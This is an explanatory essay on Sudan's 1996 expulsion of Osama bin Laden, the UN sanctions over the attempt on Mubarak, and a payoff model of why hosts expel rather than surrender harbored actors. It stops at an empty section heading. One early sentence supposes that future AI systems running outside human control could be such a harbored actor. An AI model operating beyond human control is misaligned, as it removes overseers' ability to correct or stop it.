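# Sudan's 1996 expulsion of Osama bin Laden and what happens when a harbored actor is pushed to a new haven

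## Sudan as a haven and the 1995 attempt on Egypt's president

In May 1996 Sudan expelled Osama bin Laden, who had lived in Khartoum, the capital, for about five years. Bin Laden, the son of a Saudi construction magnate, led al-Qaeda. He had co-founded the militant Islamist organization in 1988, as the Soviet army began to withdraw from Afghanistan. The United Nations had just sanctioned Sudan over a plot to kill the president of Egypt, and the American and Saudi governments were also pressing it. No state took bin Laden into custody. He flew to Afghanistan and rebuilt al-Qaeda there. His men bombed two American embassies in 1998 and carried out the attacks of 11 September 2001.

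Bin Laden became far more dangerous after Sudan expelled him in 1996. Whether the expulsion caused this is a separate question, and it matters for any *harbored actor*, meaning a person or group (or, perhaps in the future, a population of AI systems running outside human control) that a state knowingly lets operate on its territory although other states want it stopped. The *host state* shelters the actor, and the *pressing states* are the governments or international bodies that use sanctions, threats or offers to change the host's conduct. A *haven* is a place where a harbored actor can live, organize and prepare with little interference, and Sudan was a very good one in the early 1990s.

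### Why Sudan opened its doors

On 30 June 1989 a military coup brought Sudan's Islamist movement, the National Islamic Front, to power. General Omar al-Bashir became president. Hassan al-Turabi, who led the Front, supplied the regime's ideology and much of its foreign policy. The 9/11 Commission (2004), the official American inquiry into the 2001 attacks, judged that Turabi never fully controlled Bashir, though outsiders often took Turabi for the real ruler. Bashir's supporters later pushed Turabi's aside.

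The CIA's *Al-Qa'ida in Sudan, 1992-96* (2003), a retrospective review released with heavy deletions, concluded that the Front welcomed foreign militants largely because it shared their aims. Both wanted to unite Muslims across borders, topple moderate Arab governments they saw as hostile to Islamists, and reduce Western influence. Turabi's first goal was an Islamic state inside Sudan, but foreign groups were also useful to him for raising and moving money, finding recruits and giving cover to intelligence work. In 1991 he founded the Popular Arab and Islamic Conference, a recurring gathering in Khartoum that drew the Palestine Liberation Organization, Hamas and Hezbollah along with government delegations from Iran, Iraq and Libya.

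Turabi let Islamist businessmen in without visas and gave Sudanese citizenship to those who asked for it, according to former insiders who spoke to Asharq Al-Awsat for *New Secrets Revealed about Bin Laden's Years in Sudan*.

### Bin Laden's bargain

In the autumn of 1989, Turabi invited bin Laden to move his whole organization to Sudan. Bin Laden sent agents to buy property there and went home to Saudi Arabia. When Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, he offered to raise an army of Afghan war veterans to drive the Iraqis out. The Saudi monarchy turned him down and let American troops into the kingdom. He denounced the decision in public, and the government took away his passport. In April 1991, with help from a dissident member of the royal family, he left the country on the pretext of attending an Islamic gathering in Pakistan. He settled in Khartoum later that year.

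Bin Laden's departure from Saudi Arabia was an unusual kind of expulsion, because the government had at first tried to silence him by keeping him in the country. Only later, by 1994, had it frozen his assets and revoked his citizenship. This left him stateless, which mattered a great deal when Sudan looked for somewhere to send him.

According to the 9/11 Commission, bin Laden agreed with Turabi to help in the war against separatists in southern Sudan and build some roads, in return for using the country as a base for worldwide business and for preparing jihad. The CIA's field report *Terrorism* (1996) describes nearly the same bargain. In that account, the Front told bin Laden that the southern war was its most immediate worry, and he agreed to pay toward Sudan's civil defense and build a highway, the "Challenge Road", between Khartoum and Port Sudan in return for land. The CIA circulated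 the report as unevaluated intelligence, and it dates his move to Sudan to 1989, two years earlier than the Commission does.

Fisk (1993), in *Anti-Soviet warrior puts his army on the road to peace*, watched villagers line up to thank bin Laden for a highway that would cut the journey from Khartoum to the coast from 1,200 kilometers to 800. The government paid him in Sudanese currency, which he used to buy sesame and other crops for export. *Usama Bin Ladin*, a CIA profile from 1996, also lists an international airport near Port Sudan and a $50 million stake in a Khartoum bank that he capitalized with wealthy members of the Front. He and prominent Front members also held a near monopoly over the country's exports of gum, corn, sunflower and sesame. These shared investments tied Turabi's circle to bin Laden more strongly than ideology alone would have, but they also meant that his hosts would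 lose money if his businesses began to fail.

What bin Laden received was room. Fisk asked him about training camps and he laughed the idea off as the rubbish of the media and the embassies: he was a construction engineer and an agriculturalist, and he could not possibly do this job if he ran camps as well. The CIA's information was that he managed both. By January 1994 he was financing at least three camps in northern Sudan for Egyptians, Algerians, Tunisians and Palestinians, and Al-Hijrah, the company that built the road, worked with Sudanese military officials to transport and supply the trainees. Other firms served as cover for purchasing. The head of one investment company made buying trips from western Europe to the Far East, and al-Qaeda's finance officers used their business posts to acquire weapons and explosives. (Fisk's interview ended when a man calling himself a Nigerian, in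 fact a Sudanese security officer, tapped him on the arm and told him he had asked enough.)

Bin Laden also made contacts in Khartoum. Talks there in late 1991 or 1992 led to an informal understanding between al-Qaeda and Iranian operatives, and in the autumn of 1993 some al-Qaeda members went to Lebanon's Bekaa Valley for training in explosives, intelligence and security. Bin Laden set up a council, the Islamic Army Shura, to coordinate allied groups from more than a dozen countries. By 1996, according to a later CIA count, al-Qaeda had working relationships with at least 20 Sunni extremist groups.

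Some of the men around bin Laden had come to Sudan because Pakistan cracked down in 1993 on foreign veterans who had stayed on after the Afghan war. Many of these veterans faced charges of subversion or terrorism at home. That May bin Laden paid for 300 to 480 of them to travel to Sudan. This is an example of *displacement*, in which pressure stops an activity in one place and it carries on in another place or in another form. The move left Pakistan with fewer militants and Sudan with several hundred more, who now depended on bin Laden alone for money.

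### How al-Qaeda looked at the time

In 1995, foreign officials saw bin Laden mainly as a financier of other people's wars. The CIA profile calls him one of the most significant financial sponsors of Islamic extremism in the world. The State Department's *Country Reports on Terrorism 2015* names the Abu Nidal Organization, Palestine Islamic Jihad, Hamas and Hezbollah among the groups that prompted the United States to list Sudan as a state sponsor of terrorism in 1993, but it does not name al-Qaeda. The 9/11 Commission had every reason to magnify bin Laden, yet it described him in these years as "just one among many diverse terrorist barons" and warned against applying the label "al Qaeda operations" too freely to what his associates did.

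Bin Laden's network was linked to several attacks while he was based in Sudan. In December 1992 bombs went off at two hotels in Aden, Yemen, that American troops used on their way to Somalia; two people died, neither of them American. The attackers reportedly belonged to a group led by a member of bin Laden's council, and some had trained at an al-Qaeda camp in Sudan. Al-Qaeda also sent weapons and trainers to Somali militias fighting American forces, and the trainers later boasted of helping to shoot down two US helicopters in October 1993. In November 1995 a car bomb in Riyadh killed five Americans and two Indians. The four men the Saudis executed for it said bin Laden had inspired them, but nothing proves that he ordered it.

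Bin Laden's agents also apparently bought a cylinder of what they thought was weapons-grade uranium, at an asking price of $1.5 million, and then found out that it was fake. In December 1993, an al-Qaeda team began photographing targets in Nairobi. Bin Laden received its reports in Khartoum the next month, and he and his commanders chose the American embassy as an easy target for a car bomb. They attacked it in August 1998, in the first major operation al-Qaeda carried out by itself. The plan predated bin Laden's expulsion from Sudan by more than two years, which matters when judging the expulsion's effects.

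### The attack in Addis Ababa

An attack by someone other than bin Laden turned Sudan's neighbors against it. On 26 June 1995, gunmen opened fire on the motorcade of Egypt's president, Hosni Mubarak, in Addis Ababa, the Ethiopian capital, where he had flown for a summit of the Organization of African Unity. The Independent reported that at least one bullet hit the window of his armored limousine and that two of his bodyguards and two of the attackers died. Mubarak flew straight home, said he had seen one of the men shooting from a rooftop, and blamed followers of Turabi.

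Ethiopian investigators counted eleven attackers, all Egyptian members of al-Gama'a al-Islamiyya, the Egyptian Islamic Group, which had been fighting Mubarak's government for years. Two died at the scene. Investigators had three in custody within two days, and security forces killed three more in hiding five days after the attack. Ethiopia said the remaining three were sheltering in Sudan.

Sources differ on who was behind the attack. The Islamic Group claimed it, and the 9/11 Commission accepts that claim. But a CIA annual report quoted in Unredacted's *As you see, I look sound and safe and fine* (2011) names Egyptian Islamic Jihad, whose leader Ayman al-Zawahiri later became bin Laden's deputy, and the insiders in Asharq Al-Awsat say both groups took part. Egyptian Islamic Jihad's involvement would link the plot much more closely to bin Laden. The Commission wrote only that bin Laden had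 helped the would-be killers, without describing the help, and the CIA's 2003 review is similarly brief about his role.

The case against the Sudanese state is more detailed, and much of it appears in the government's own rebuttal. In *Letter dated 11 January 1996 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan*, Yassin (1996), Sudan's ambassador to the UN, answered Ethiopia's findings one at a time. The captured men said they had worked on a farm their organization ran in Soba, a suburb of Khartoum. Yassin replied that foreigners could lawfully do business there. The suspects carried Sudanese passports, which he called forgeries with serial numbers that matched no official series. Ethiopia said the weapons had come from Khartoum in a box labeled for Sudan's General Security Bureau, and he thought it naive to believe that such sophisticated plotters would be so careless. He also objected that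 the whole account rested on prisoners' statements that no court had tested.

That last objection was fair in January 1996, but it is weaker now because people who served the regime have since conceded much of the charge. Qutbi al-Mahdi, a former Sudanese intelligence chief, told Asharq Al-Awsat that Ali Osman Taha, later Bashir's vice president, had given the plotters money and logistical support, though he described this role as limited. Turabi also accused Taha, though the two were enemies by then. The article is unreliable on dates (it puts the 1998 American missile strike on a Khartoum factory in 1995), and some of its sources are anonymous, but Mahdi spoke under his own name and had no obvious reason to invent an admission that damaged his own side. It seems safe to say that at least one very senior official helped, but it is much less clear whether Bashir or Turabi knew beforehand.

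### Three wanted men

Thirty-two days after the attack, Ethiopia asked Sudan to hand over the three fugitives under a 1964 extradition treaty, and at first it kept the request quiet. The Sudanese government dismissed its interior minister, its chief of external security and a few other officials. At the UN Security Council's *3627th Meeting* (1996), Ethiopia's delegate complained that the dismissals were meant to keep his country silent. Sudan's delegate said a thorough search had found no sign that two of the men had ever entered the country. He admitted that a man with one of the names Ethiopia had supplied for the third had flown Sudan Airways from Addis Ababa to Khartoum, but said the police could not find him.

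Yassin mocked the descriptions of the suspects, one of which gave little more than a thin build, no glasses and a Casio watch on the left wrist. The prime suspect, Mustafa Hamza, was easier to identify. In April 1996 he gave a newspaper interview from Kunar province in Afghanistan, and Yassin (1996), in *Letter dated 24 June 1996 from the Permanent Representative of the Sudan*, offered this as proof that Sudan was not hiding him. Mohammed (1996), in *Letter dated 10 July 1996 from the Permanent Representative of Ethiopia*, answered that wherever Hamza might have been on a given day, his home, his wife and his four children were in Sudan. Hamza could well have been in Kunar for the interview while his home and family were in Sudan.

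Ethiopia was asking for *surrender*, which means handing a harbored actor into another state's custody. Surrender needs a *recipient state* that is willing and legally able to take the person, and Ethiopia was one, with a court and a treaty with Sudan. If Yassin's account is right, his government had already honored the same treaty by surrendering the hijackers of an Ethiopian plane. Surrendered suspects could have faced a death sentence. Amnesty International recorded that three Egyptians held by Ethiopia were sentenced to death in September 1996 for the attempt on Mubarak.

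*Expulsion* means making the harbored actor leave without handing it to anyone. The Security Council took up Ethiopia's demand for the three suspects in January 1996 and backed it with sanctions that spring. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General pursuant to Security Council resolution 1054 (1996)* (1996), Sudan replied that it had "requested and effected the departure" of a foreign national with alleged links to terrorist groups. This was bin Laden, who left on 19 May and was not one of the three suspects. Yassin called him an "Arab investor" in his June letter. Sudan still said it had no trace of two of the suspects and did not know who the third was. But according to the account in Asharq Al-Awsat, two of the plotters had returned to Khartoum after the attack, and the Sudanese had later expelled them too, to Afghanistan.

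## The UN demands and sanctions on Sudan

Ethiopia first took its demand for the three suspects to other African governments. The Organization of African Unity (OAU), the forerunner of the African Union, issued statements on 11 September and 19 December 1995 asking Sudan to extradite the men and stop supporting terrorists. In December it urged Sudan to "look for, locate and extradite" them, wording that allowed that Sudan might not know where they were. Yassin quoted the phrase in his January letter, which the United Nations circulated to the Security Council. He complained that Ethiopia, which then chaired the OAU, had bypassed the organization two days after the December meeting.

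### Resolution 1044: a request with no penalty

On 31 January 1996 the Security Council made the OAU's requests its own. The United Nations reported that the vote was unanimous. *Resolution 1044 (1996)* called on Sudan to extradite "the three suspects sheltering in the Sudan" to Ethiopia under the 1964 treaty. It also called on Sudan to stop helping and sheltering terrorists, and to respect the UN and OAU charters in its dealings with its neighbors. The requests for extradition and an end to shelter stayed almost the same in everything the Council did afterwards. Neither this resolution nor the later ones named the suspects, although Ethiopia had given Sudan names.

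The Council asked the Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, to seek Sudan's cooperation and report within 60 days. It attached no threat and did not invoke Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which lets it authorize force or order every member state to impose sanctions.

Boutros-Ghali sent an envoy to Ethiopia, Eritrea, Uganda, Egypt, Tunisia and Sudan, and reported on 11 March that Sudan had met neither request. On the question of shelter, he relied on Sudan's neighbors, writing that all those the envoy visited had accused Sudan of supporting terrorists on their soil. Yassin attacked this evidence at the UN Security Council's *3660th Meeting* (1996). He said that the envoy had visited only four of Sudan's ten neighbors, and that two of those four backed rebels inside Sudan. He also said that the envoy had not met the prisoners in Ethiopia whose confessions supported the case.

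Yassin had a point about the choice of witnesses, but some of the accusations were very specific. Uganda's delegate gave the Council dates, places and unit sizes for raids by the Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group with bases in Sudan. He said the group had murdered more than 200 civilians at Atiak in April 1995, and that Sudanese army trucks had picked up the raiders and their loot after another attack. For Uganda, the "terrorist elements" that Sudan had to stop sheltering were mainly Ugandan rebels, while Egypt and Ethiopia had other people in mind, and the Americans had different people in mind from either.

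### Resolution 1054: binding but mild

On 26 April, in *Security Council resolution 1054 (1996)*, the Council declared that Sudan's failure to comply was itself a threat to international peace and security. That finding allowed it to act under Chapter VII, and it demanded the compliance it had previously called for. From 10 May, every state had to reduce the number and rank of staff at Sudanese embassies and consulates, control the movements of those who stayed, and restrict visits by Sudan's government members, officials and armed forces. The Council also asked international organizations not to hold conferences in Sudan. It would review the matter 60 days after the measures began, and they would last until it decided that Sudan had complied.

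These measures did not restrict Sudan's trade, its arms purchases or its national airline. South Korea's delegate described them as symbolic, and Guinea-Bissau's said he could vote for them because they seemed to carry no economic cost for civilians. Ethiopia's delegate had wanted a full arms embargo and a ban on Sudan Airways' international flights, which he said the authorities used to shuttle terrorists and their weapons. He told the Council that expediency had clearly won over principle that day.

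States were also slow to report that they had complied with the Council's orders. By early July, 40 of the United Nations' 185 members had replied. Fifteen said they had carried out both the embassy measures and the travel limits. Sixteen more reported only the travel limits, half of them because they and Sudan had no embassies in each other's capitals.

The UN Security Council passed the resolution by thirteen votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. Sergey Lavrov, later Russia's foreign minister, said nobody had shown the Council convincing evidence of Khartoum's part in the attack or of where the suspects were. He also objected that the Council was asking Sudan for things nobody could check, such as friendly relations with its neighbors. Without a test for compliance, he argued, the Council could leave Sudan under sanctions indefinitely, and he expected it to add harsher ones.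 He let the resolution pass because each state would decide for itself how to carry out the diplomatic measures. China's delegate said that punishing Sudan before there was "incontrovertible evidence" would set a bad precedent. He disliked the reference to further measures and repeated China's January reservation about the demand to stop supporting terrorists.

The American delegate, Edward Gnehm, did not share these doubts about the evidence. In remarks quoted in *Khartoum's Central Role in the Assassination Attempt on Egyptian President Hosni Mubarak* (2001), he said the Sudanese authorities had known where the three men were before, during and after the attack, and still knew after Ethiopia had asked for them. But according to Yassin, Ethiopia was withholding some of its proof for security reasons, so the abstainers had reason to complain that they were being asked to vote without seeing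 all the evidence. Sudanese insiders' later admissions weakened that objection, but Lavrov's complaint that there was no test for compliance looks justified in hindsight, as the measures stayed in force for more than five years.

### Could Sudan comply by sending the suspects away?

The Council slightly changed its extradition demand between January, when it asked Sudan to act "to extradite" suspects "sheltering" there, and April, when it demanded action "to ensure extradition" of suspects "sheltered" there. Germany's delegate took the new wording to mean that Sudan had to make sure Ethiopia could prosecute the men even if they had already left. He said Sudan "cannot free itself from its obligations by allowing the suspects to leave".

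Indonesia's delegate, who also voted in favor, read the same words more narrowly. He said extradition was a legal matter between two states, and Sudan could extradite only people on its own territory. By August the British were siding with Germany. Their ambassador thought Sudan might have helped at least one of the suspects to leave, and said that if so, it still had to secure his extradition.

The German and British reading closes a loophole. If a host state can satisfy a demand for surrender by flying the wanted man to another country, it will usually do that rather than hand him over. But it is hard to see how Sudan could have delivered a man from a part of Afghanistan that the Afghan government did not control. Sudan could comply easily only while the suspects were within its reach, and if it did help them leave, it gave up that chance.

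### Bin Laden's absence from the resolutions

None of the three resolutions that the Security Council passed against Sudan in 1996 names bin Laden. The United States was separately demanding that he leave Sudan at the same time, and the Clinton Library also treats the American and UN demands as separate matters in its guide to the White House records on Sudan.

Because of this omission, only the general demand that Sudan stop sheltering "terrorist elements" could apply to bin Laden. The extradition demand covered three men wanted for one crime and specified where they were to go, but the general demand gave no destination. The resolutions did not require Sudan to hand bin Laden to anyone, or any other government to take him or put him on trial. Even Germany's strict reading did not change this, since it concerned only the extradition of the three suspects. Sudan could therefore comply with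 regard to bin Laden by making him leave for any other country.

On 31 May, Sudan told the Council that it had arranged the departure of an unnamed foreigner, and presented this as a step against terrorism in general. Boutros-Ghali passed the news on in July without comment, setting out the Council's demands alongside Sudan's denials. At the August debate, recorded in the United Nations' *Security Council to Impose Aircraft Sanctions on Sudan in 90 Days* (1996), Sudan's new ambassador, El Fatih Erwa, said his country had expelled all the foreigners whom various governments suspected, even those nobody had accused of a crime, because it wanted to be "out of the circle of suspicion".

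Some members gave Sudan a little credit for this. Indonesia's delegate thought its efforts followed the spirit of the demand about terrorism, and Britain's noted that Sudan was distancing itself from some of the groups it had supported. Gnehm called Sudan's efforts a phony public relations campaign. No delegate who spoke is on record as asking where any of the expelled men had gone, other than the three suspects. By then, bin Laden had been in Afghanistan for three months.

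The expulsion also did nothing to end the sanctions. The Council moved to tighten the pressure after bin Laden had left because Sudan had not produced the three suspects. His departure was therefore not a condition the UN had set for lifting the sanctions. At most it was a gesture that Sudan hoped the members would count in its favor.

### The flight ban that never began

On 16 August 1996 the Council adopted resolution 1070, again under Chapter VII and again by thirteen votes to none, with Russia and China abstaining. It repeated its earlier demands and added the penalty Ethiopia had asked for in April. Every state was to refuse takeoff, landing and overflight to aircraft registered in Sudan, or owned, leased or operated by Sudan Airways or the Sudanese government. The Council gave itself 90 days, until mid-November, to set a starting date for the ban and work out the details, and it asked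 the Secretary-General to report on Sudan's compliance by 15 November.

Several members who voted in favor presented this delay as an incentive. South Korea's delegate stressed that the resolution required no immediate forceful measures, and France's said the sanctions were not inevitable. Gnehm called the method "measured, incremental pressure". Lavrov again objected that the Council had given no criteria for lifting the sanctions, and said it had not considered how a ban would affect civilians. He also wanted the members to look at proposals from Interpol, the international police organization, and at the closed trials of the captured men in Addis Ababa. China's delegate argued that more sanctions might worsen the problem, and said the sponsors had rejected his amendments.

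Boutros-Ghali sent Lakhdar Brahimi, a veteran Algerian diplomat, to Khartoum from 26 to 30 October. The United Nations' *Rapport du Secrétaire général présenté en application de la résolution 1070 (1996)* (1996) records that Sudanese officials told him they had brought back entry visas, begun reviewing the status of everyone who had come in without one, and asked a number of Egyptians, Palestinians and "Arab Afghans" to leave, bin Laden among them. They conceded that the open-door policy of 1990 might have made it easy for some terrorists to get in. They also reminded Brahimi that Sudan had extradited people before, including several hijackers and the Venezuelan known as Carlos, who had carried out attacks in Europe. This did little to help their case, since it showed that Sudan could surrender a wanted man when it chose to.

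Government officials, trade unions, aid organizations and private airlines gave Brahimi petitions and memoranda warning that a flight ban would harm civilians. They were most worried about medical care but also expected economic damage. Many of them had an obvious interest in stopping the ban. The report includes their warnings but doesn't estimate how many people would suffer or which supplies would stop, so it is not strictly a humanitarian assessment. Boutros-Ghali concluded that Sudan's compliance had changed little since July.

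By the logic of resolution 1070, that conclusion should have led the Council to set a date for grounding the airline, but it never did. Humanitarian concerns were probably a large part of the reason. Gnehm had promised in August that relief would continue even if it did, and Chile's delegate had said that the fight against terrorism must not hurt innocent people. After such assurances, it would have been awkward to cut air links to one of the world's poorest countries, in the middle of a civil war, over three men who might no longer be there. The embassy and travel limits in resolution 1054 therefore remained the strongest binding measures the UN put into force over the attempt on Mubarak.

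### What became of the three suspects

Sudan's account of the suspects changed over 1996. In August, Erwa said that Sudan had given Ethiopia one man's boarding pass, and that Ethiopia had then treated it as proof of Sudanese involvement. He also said that one of the three suspects was fictitious, so that Sudan was "being required to chase mirages". By late October, Sudanese officials were treating all three as real. They told Brahimi that one was certainly in Afghanistan, that another seemed to have gone to Kenya, and that the last might be dead. They also now acknowledged that one of the three might have entered Sudan at some point.

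The man in Afghanistan was Mustafa Hamza, the prime suspect. In an April 1996 interview, he said he had been there for eight months. If so, he arrived around August 1995, within weeks of Ethiopia's request to Sudan and long before the Council first voted. Hamza had good reason to clear Sudan, and Ethiopia's delegate called the interview a ploy. Still, Erwa told the Council that the Afghan foreign minister had confirmed that Hamza was in an area outside the Afghan government's control, and the British suspicion that Sudan had helped someone leave also suggests that Hamza had left Sudan.

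Hamza reportedly went on from Afghanistan to Iran. Egypt had him in custody by 2005, about a decade after the attack, and an Egyptian court sentenced him to death. Iran reportedly handed him over, possibly with others from the group. The evidence about Iran is weaker than the evidence for his stay in Afghanistan, but it is fairly clear that Egypt held him and that Sudan did not hand him over. The fate of the other two is much less certain, and the claims about Kenya and a death come from a government that had already changed its story.

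The three men whom Ethiopia captured in 1995 fared very differently. A lawyer for the Islamic Group later asked the Egyptian government to seek the release of three members who had spent more than 17 years in Ethiopian prisons, according to Egypt Independent's *Foreign Ministry asks Ethiopia about Egyptians detained in Mubarak assassination attempt*. Ethiopia had evidently not carried out their death sentences, but imprisonment had kept them from operating.

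### Did the sanctions work?

Cortright, Lopez and Gerber (2001), in *Refinement and Reform in UN Sanctions*, reviewed fourteen UN sanctions cases since 1990 and put Sudan among the nine with little or no impact. They counted a case as at least partly successful if the sanctions helped produce partial compliance, a negotiated settlement or a weaker military for an abusive regime. Their entry on Sudan is somewhat careless, since at one point they list the case as an arms embargo, which Ethiopia requested but never got. The rating also looks harsh by their own standard of partial compliance, because Sudan expelled militants and tightened its borders. It is unclear how much of this the UN measures caused, since the United States was separately pressing Sudan at the same time.

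The Targeted Sanctions Consortium (2019), an international group of scholars and officials, built a database of sanctions on 23 countries between 1991 and 2014, divided into 63 episodes, according to the Graduate Institute in Geneva. In *Designing UN Targeted Sanctions*, the group distinguishes three purposes. Sanctions can *coerce* a target into changing its behavior, *constrain* it by cutting off money or goods it needs, or *signal* that it has broken a norm. For each purpose, the group rates how far the policy goal was reached and how much the sanctions contributed on separate five-point scales, so a good outcome that had other causes does not count as a success for the sanctions.

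The sanctions failed completely to coerce Sudan on extradition. The outcome on shelter was much better, but the sanctions' contribution is uncertain and may be small. They hardly constrained Sudan, because limits on diplomats and official visits took away nothing a government needs to host militants, and the measures did not cover bin Laden's farms, bank stake or road contracts. They worked better as a signal. Three African members, Botswana, Egypt and Guinea-Bissau, helped sponsor resolution 1054, and their support made it harder for Khartoum to dismiss the affair as a Western campaign. Even so, Ethiopia's delegate thought that such weak measures sent a confusing message.

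The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1372 (2001)* ended the sanctions immediately on 28 September 2001, seventeen days after al-Qaeda's attacks on New York and Washington. Fourteen members voted in favor and the United States abstained, according to the United Nations' *Daily Press Briefing by the Office of the Spokesman for the Secretary-General* (2001). Sudan had still not handed over any of the three suspects. The American delegate, James Cunningham, called this unsatisfactory, but said that the United States, Egypt and Ethiopia all believed the men had left Sudan and that its government had taken substantial steps to meet the Council's demands. In practice, the Council had come to accept Indonesia's view that Sudan could extradite only people who were in the country.

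That same day the Council adopted resolution 1373, which, as Cortright and colleagues point out, obliges every state to deny terrorists safe haven and make sure they face justice. Cunningham's request to Sudan was closer to the old approach. In remarks published by International Information Programs (2001), a State Department office, he said Washington expected Sudan to show its commitment by "taking every step to expel terrorists and deny them safe haven".

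## Why Sudan expelled bin Laden and did not surrender him

By early 1996 Sudan's leaders could keep bin Laden, expel him or surrender him. They expelled him in May, after Sudanese, American and Saudi officials had discussed all three options in secret talks that spring.

### The host's choice

A host state's best option depends on the guest's value to it, the harm from the pressure, the relief it expects for giving in, the anger of its supporters at home, and the chance that another state will take the guest. A small payoff comparison shows how these factors combine. The numbers are invented and are not estimates for Sudan.

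Suppose a host that keeps its guest loses 10 points to outside pressure and gains 4 from his money and help. If it expels him, the pressure falls by 6 points, but the host loses 1 because its supporters grumble. If it surrenders him, the pressure falls by 9 points, but the host loses 3 because its supporters feel betrayed. If it tries to surrender him and nobody will take him, it falls back on expulsion, with its supporters as angry as if it had handed him over.

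| Option | Guest's value | Cost of pressure | Relief | Supporters' anger | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep | 4 | −10 | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Expel | 0 | −10 | 6 | −1 | −5 |
| Surrender, and a recipient accepts | 0 | −10 | 9 | −3 | −4 |
| Try to surrender, but no recipient accepts | 0 | −10 | 6 | −3 | −7 |

If a recipient is certain to accept, the host does best by surrendering its guest. If none will, attempting surrender is the worst choice and expulsion is the best. If *p* is the chance of finding a recipient, an attempt at surrender is worth −4*p* − 7(1 − *p*), or 3*p* − 7, which exceeds the −5 from expulsion only when *p* is above two-thirds. This host would therefore expel its guest even if it saw a 50% chance of finding a recipient.

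The 10 points of pressure appear in every row, so they cancel out, and the host's choice depends on how much of the pressure it expects to remove. Expulsion is better for the host than keeping the guest when the relief minus the anger exceeds his value to the host, here 6 − 1 against 4. If the pressing states signal that expulsion alone will earn only 3 points of relief, the payoff from expulsion drops to −8, and a host with no recipient in sight keeps its guest. Pressing states that want a surrender therefore have to find a recipient as well as withhold rewards for anything less.

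This comparison treats the host as a single decision-maker, which Sudan's government was not, and leaves out what a surrendered man might tell his interrogators about his hosts.

### What the Americans asked for

The United States put Sudan on its list of state sponsors of terrorism in August 1993. According to *The Politics of Sanctions Compliance* (Corda 2022), a doctoral thesis on why governments give in to sanctions, American law then barred arms sales and most aid to Sudan, although Washington had already stopped the aid over the country's debts and the 1989 coup. Restrictions on loans also made it harder for Sudan to deal with international lenders. In the autumn of 1995, the White House reviewed its policy and decided to isolate Sudan further.

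On 6 February 1996 the State Department suspended work at its embassy in Khartoum and pulled out the remaining Americans. Barton Gellman reconstructed the decision, and the secret contacts that followed, in an October 2001 Washington Post article collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *The Washington Post, by Staff*. The CIA's station chief had campaigned for the withdrawal after he and his staff twice fought off attackers, once armed with a knife and once with claw hammers. The ambassador, Timothy Carney, and David Shinn, who ran the State Department's East Africa desk, thought the threat was bogus. Washington had also received a tip that Sudan planned to assassinate Anthony Lake, the national security adviser. Most American analysts later considered the tip a false alarm. David Rose reported in Vanity Fair that a ring of informants had been selling the CIA invented stories about Sudan.

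On Carney's last night in the country, the foreign minister, Ali Osman Taha, invited him and Shinn to dinner and asked what Sudan could do to improve its reputation in Washington. (Turabi later accused Taha of helping the plotters against Mubarak.) The two diplomats had a long list, with bin Laden near the top. Taha did not object to expelling him, but he did not agree to it that night. According to the 9/11 Commission's *Responses to Al Qaeda's Initial Assaults*, Carney was instructed only to push for expulsion and had no legal basis to go further, because no American court had charged bin Laden.

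On 3 March, Major General Elfatih Erwa, then Sudan's minister of state for defense and later its UN ambassador, arrived unannounced at a hotel in Arlington, Virginia. Carney and Shinn were waiting for him, but officers from the CIA's Africa division ran the meeting. Five days later the Americans set out their demands in a two-page memorandum on how Sudan could improve relations. Gellman counted six demands, while the 9/11 Commission staff statement *Diplomacy* lists eight. In both accounts, the only demand concerning bin Laden was for the names, travel dates and passport details of the fighters he had brought into Sudan. The CIA said it knew of about 200 of them.

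Sudan received a spoken request to expel bin Laden and a written request for details about his followers. The Commission's staff found that the American government never asked Sudan to surrender him into American custody.

It was also unclear what Sudan would get in return. The memorandum's title suggested that relations would improve, but in the endnotes to the 9/11 Commission's final report, Carney complains that the White House offered no "carrots" to Sudanese moderates who might have cooperated. Sudan had to guess how much relief it would get, and it seems to have guessed too high. After bin Laden left, the embassy stayed closed and the UN Security Council voted for harsher sanctions. In November 1997, President Clinton added restrictions on trade and financial dealings with Sudan.

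### The offer to watch him

Erwa first proposed keeping bin Laden in Sudan and having the security services watch him on Washington's behalf. Qutbi al-Mahdi, then an adviser to President Bashir, told Rose that he and his colleagues had argued for this. They said that bin Laden was under supervision in Sudan and they knew everything about him, but that if he were expelled, he would have no choice but to become a full-time radical.

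This argument looks better in hindsight than it did in 1996. Sudanese intelligence did keep files on bin Laden and his followers, with photographs and family details. But the same government had let him run training camps, and its military officials had helped move and supply the trainees. Accepting the offer would have required the Americans to rely on his hosts to report on him honestly while he was still investing in their country. It would also have left him with his businesses and camps, the things the White House most wanted to take from him.

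### Saudi Arabia as a recipient

Saudi Arabia was the obvious place to send bin Laden. By late 1995 the State Department and the CIA had learned that Sudanese and Saudi officials were discussing his expulsion, and Carney encouraged the Sudanese to continue. According to the Commission's staff, Sudan offered to expel him to Saudi Arabia and asked the Saudis to pardon him. The Saudis wanted him out of Sudan, but they refused to pardon him and did not want him back.

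The Saudis' stated reason for refusing bin Laden was that they had revoked his citizenship. This sounds like an excuse, since a government can imprison people who are not its citizens. American officials gave Gellman other explanations: the Saudis feared a backlash from fundamentalist opponents, bin Laden was an heir to one of the country's most influential families, and one diplomat thought the Saudis were offended that Sudan had taken the matter to the Americans.

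Prince Turki bin Faisal, who ran Saudi intelligence at the time, gave a different account. In an interview covered in Dawn's *Riyadh recognized Taliban govt on Islamabad*, he said that Bashir had agreed to hand bin Laden over but wanted a guarantee that the Saudis would not prosecute him. The Saudis replied that nobody was above the law. Turki also denied that his government had refused bin Laden, according to notes of his 2003 interview with the 9/11 Commission that Swan (2023) obtained.

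These accounts conflict less than they appear to. Sudan wanted a pardon or immunity for bin Laden, and the Saudis turned down an offer on those terms, so Turki could say that his government had not refused bin Laden himself. But his version also makes his government look principled, and the Commission's finding that the Saudis did not want bin Laden on any terms fits better with what American officials remembered. The condition still matters, because a return home with a promise of no prosecution would hardly have been a surrender. Such a return would have spared Sudan's leaders much of their supporters' anger, but the condition made the handover less attractive to Saudi Arabia, the one country with an obvious claim to him.

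It is unclear how firmly the Americans pressed the Saudis. Clinton later said he had "pleaded" with them. Some American diplomats told Gellman that the White House had not pushed very hard, because it also needed Saudi help with the Israeli-Palestinian talks and with air patrols over Iraq. In a 2002 talk, described in Princeton University's *Government let bin Laden slip, Gellman says*, Gellman said that bin Laden did not come up when cabinet members and heads of government met. Steven Simon, then the White House's director for counterterrorism, said he would have been shocked if the Saudis had agreed.

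### The missing American indictment

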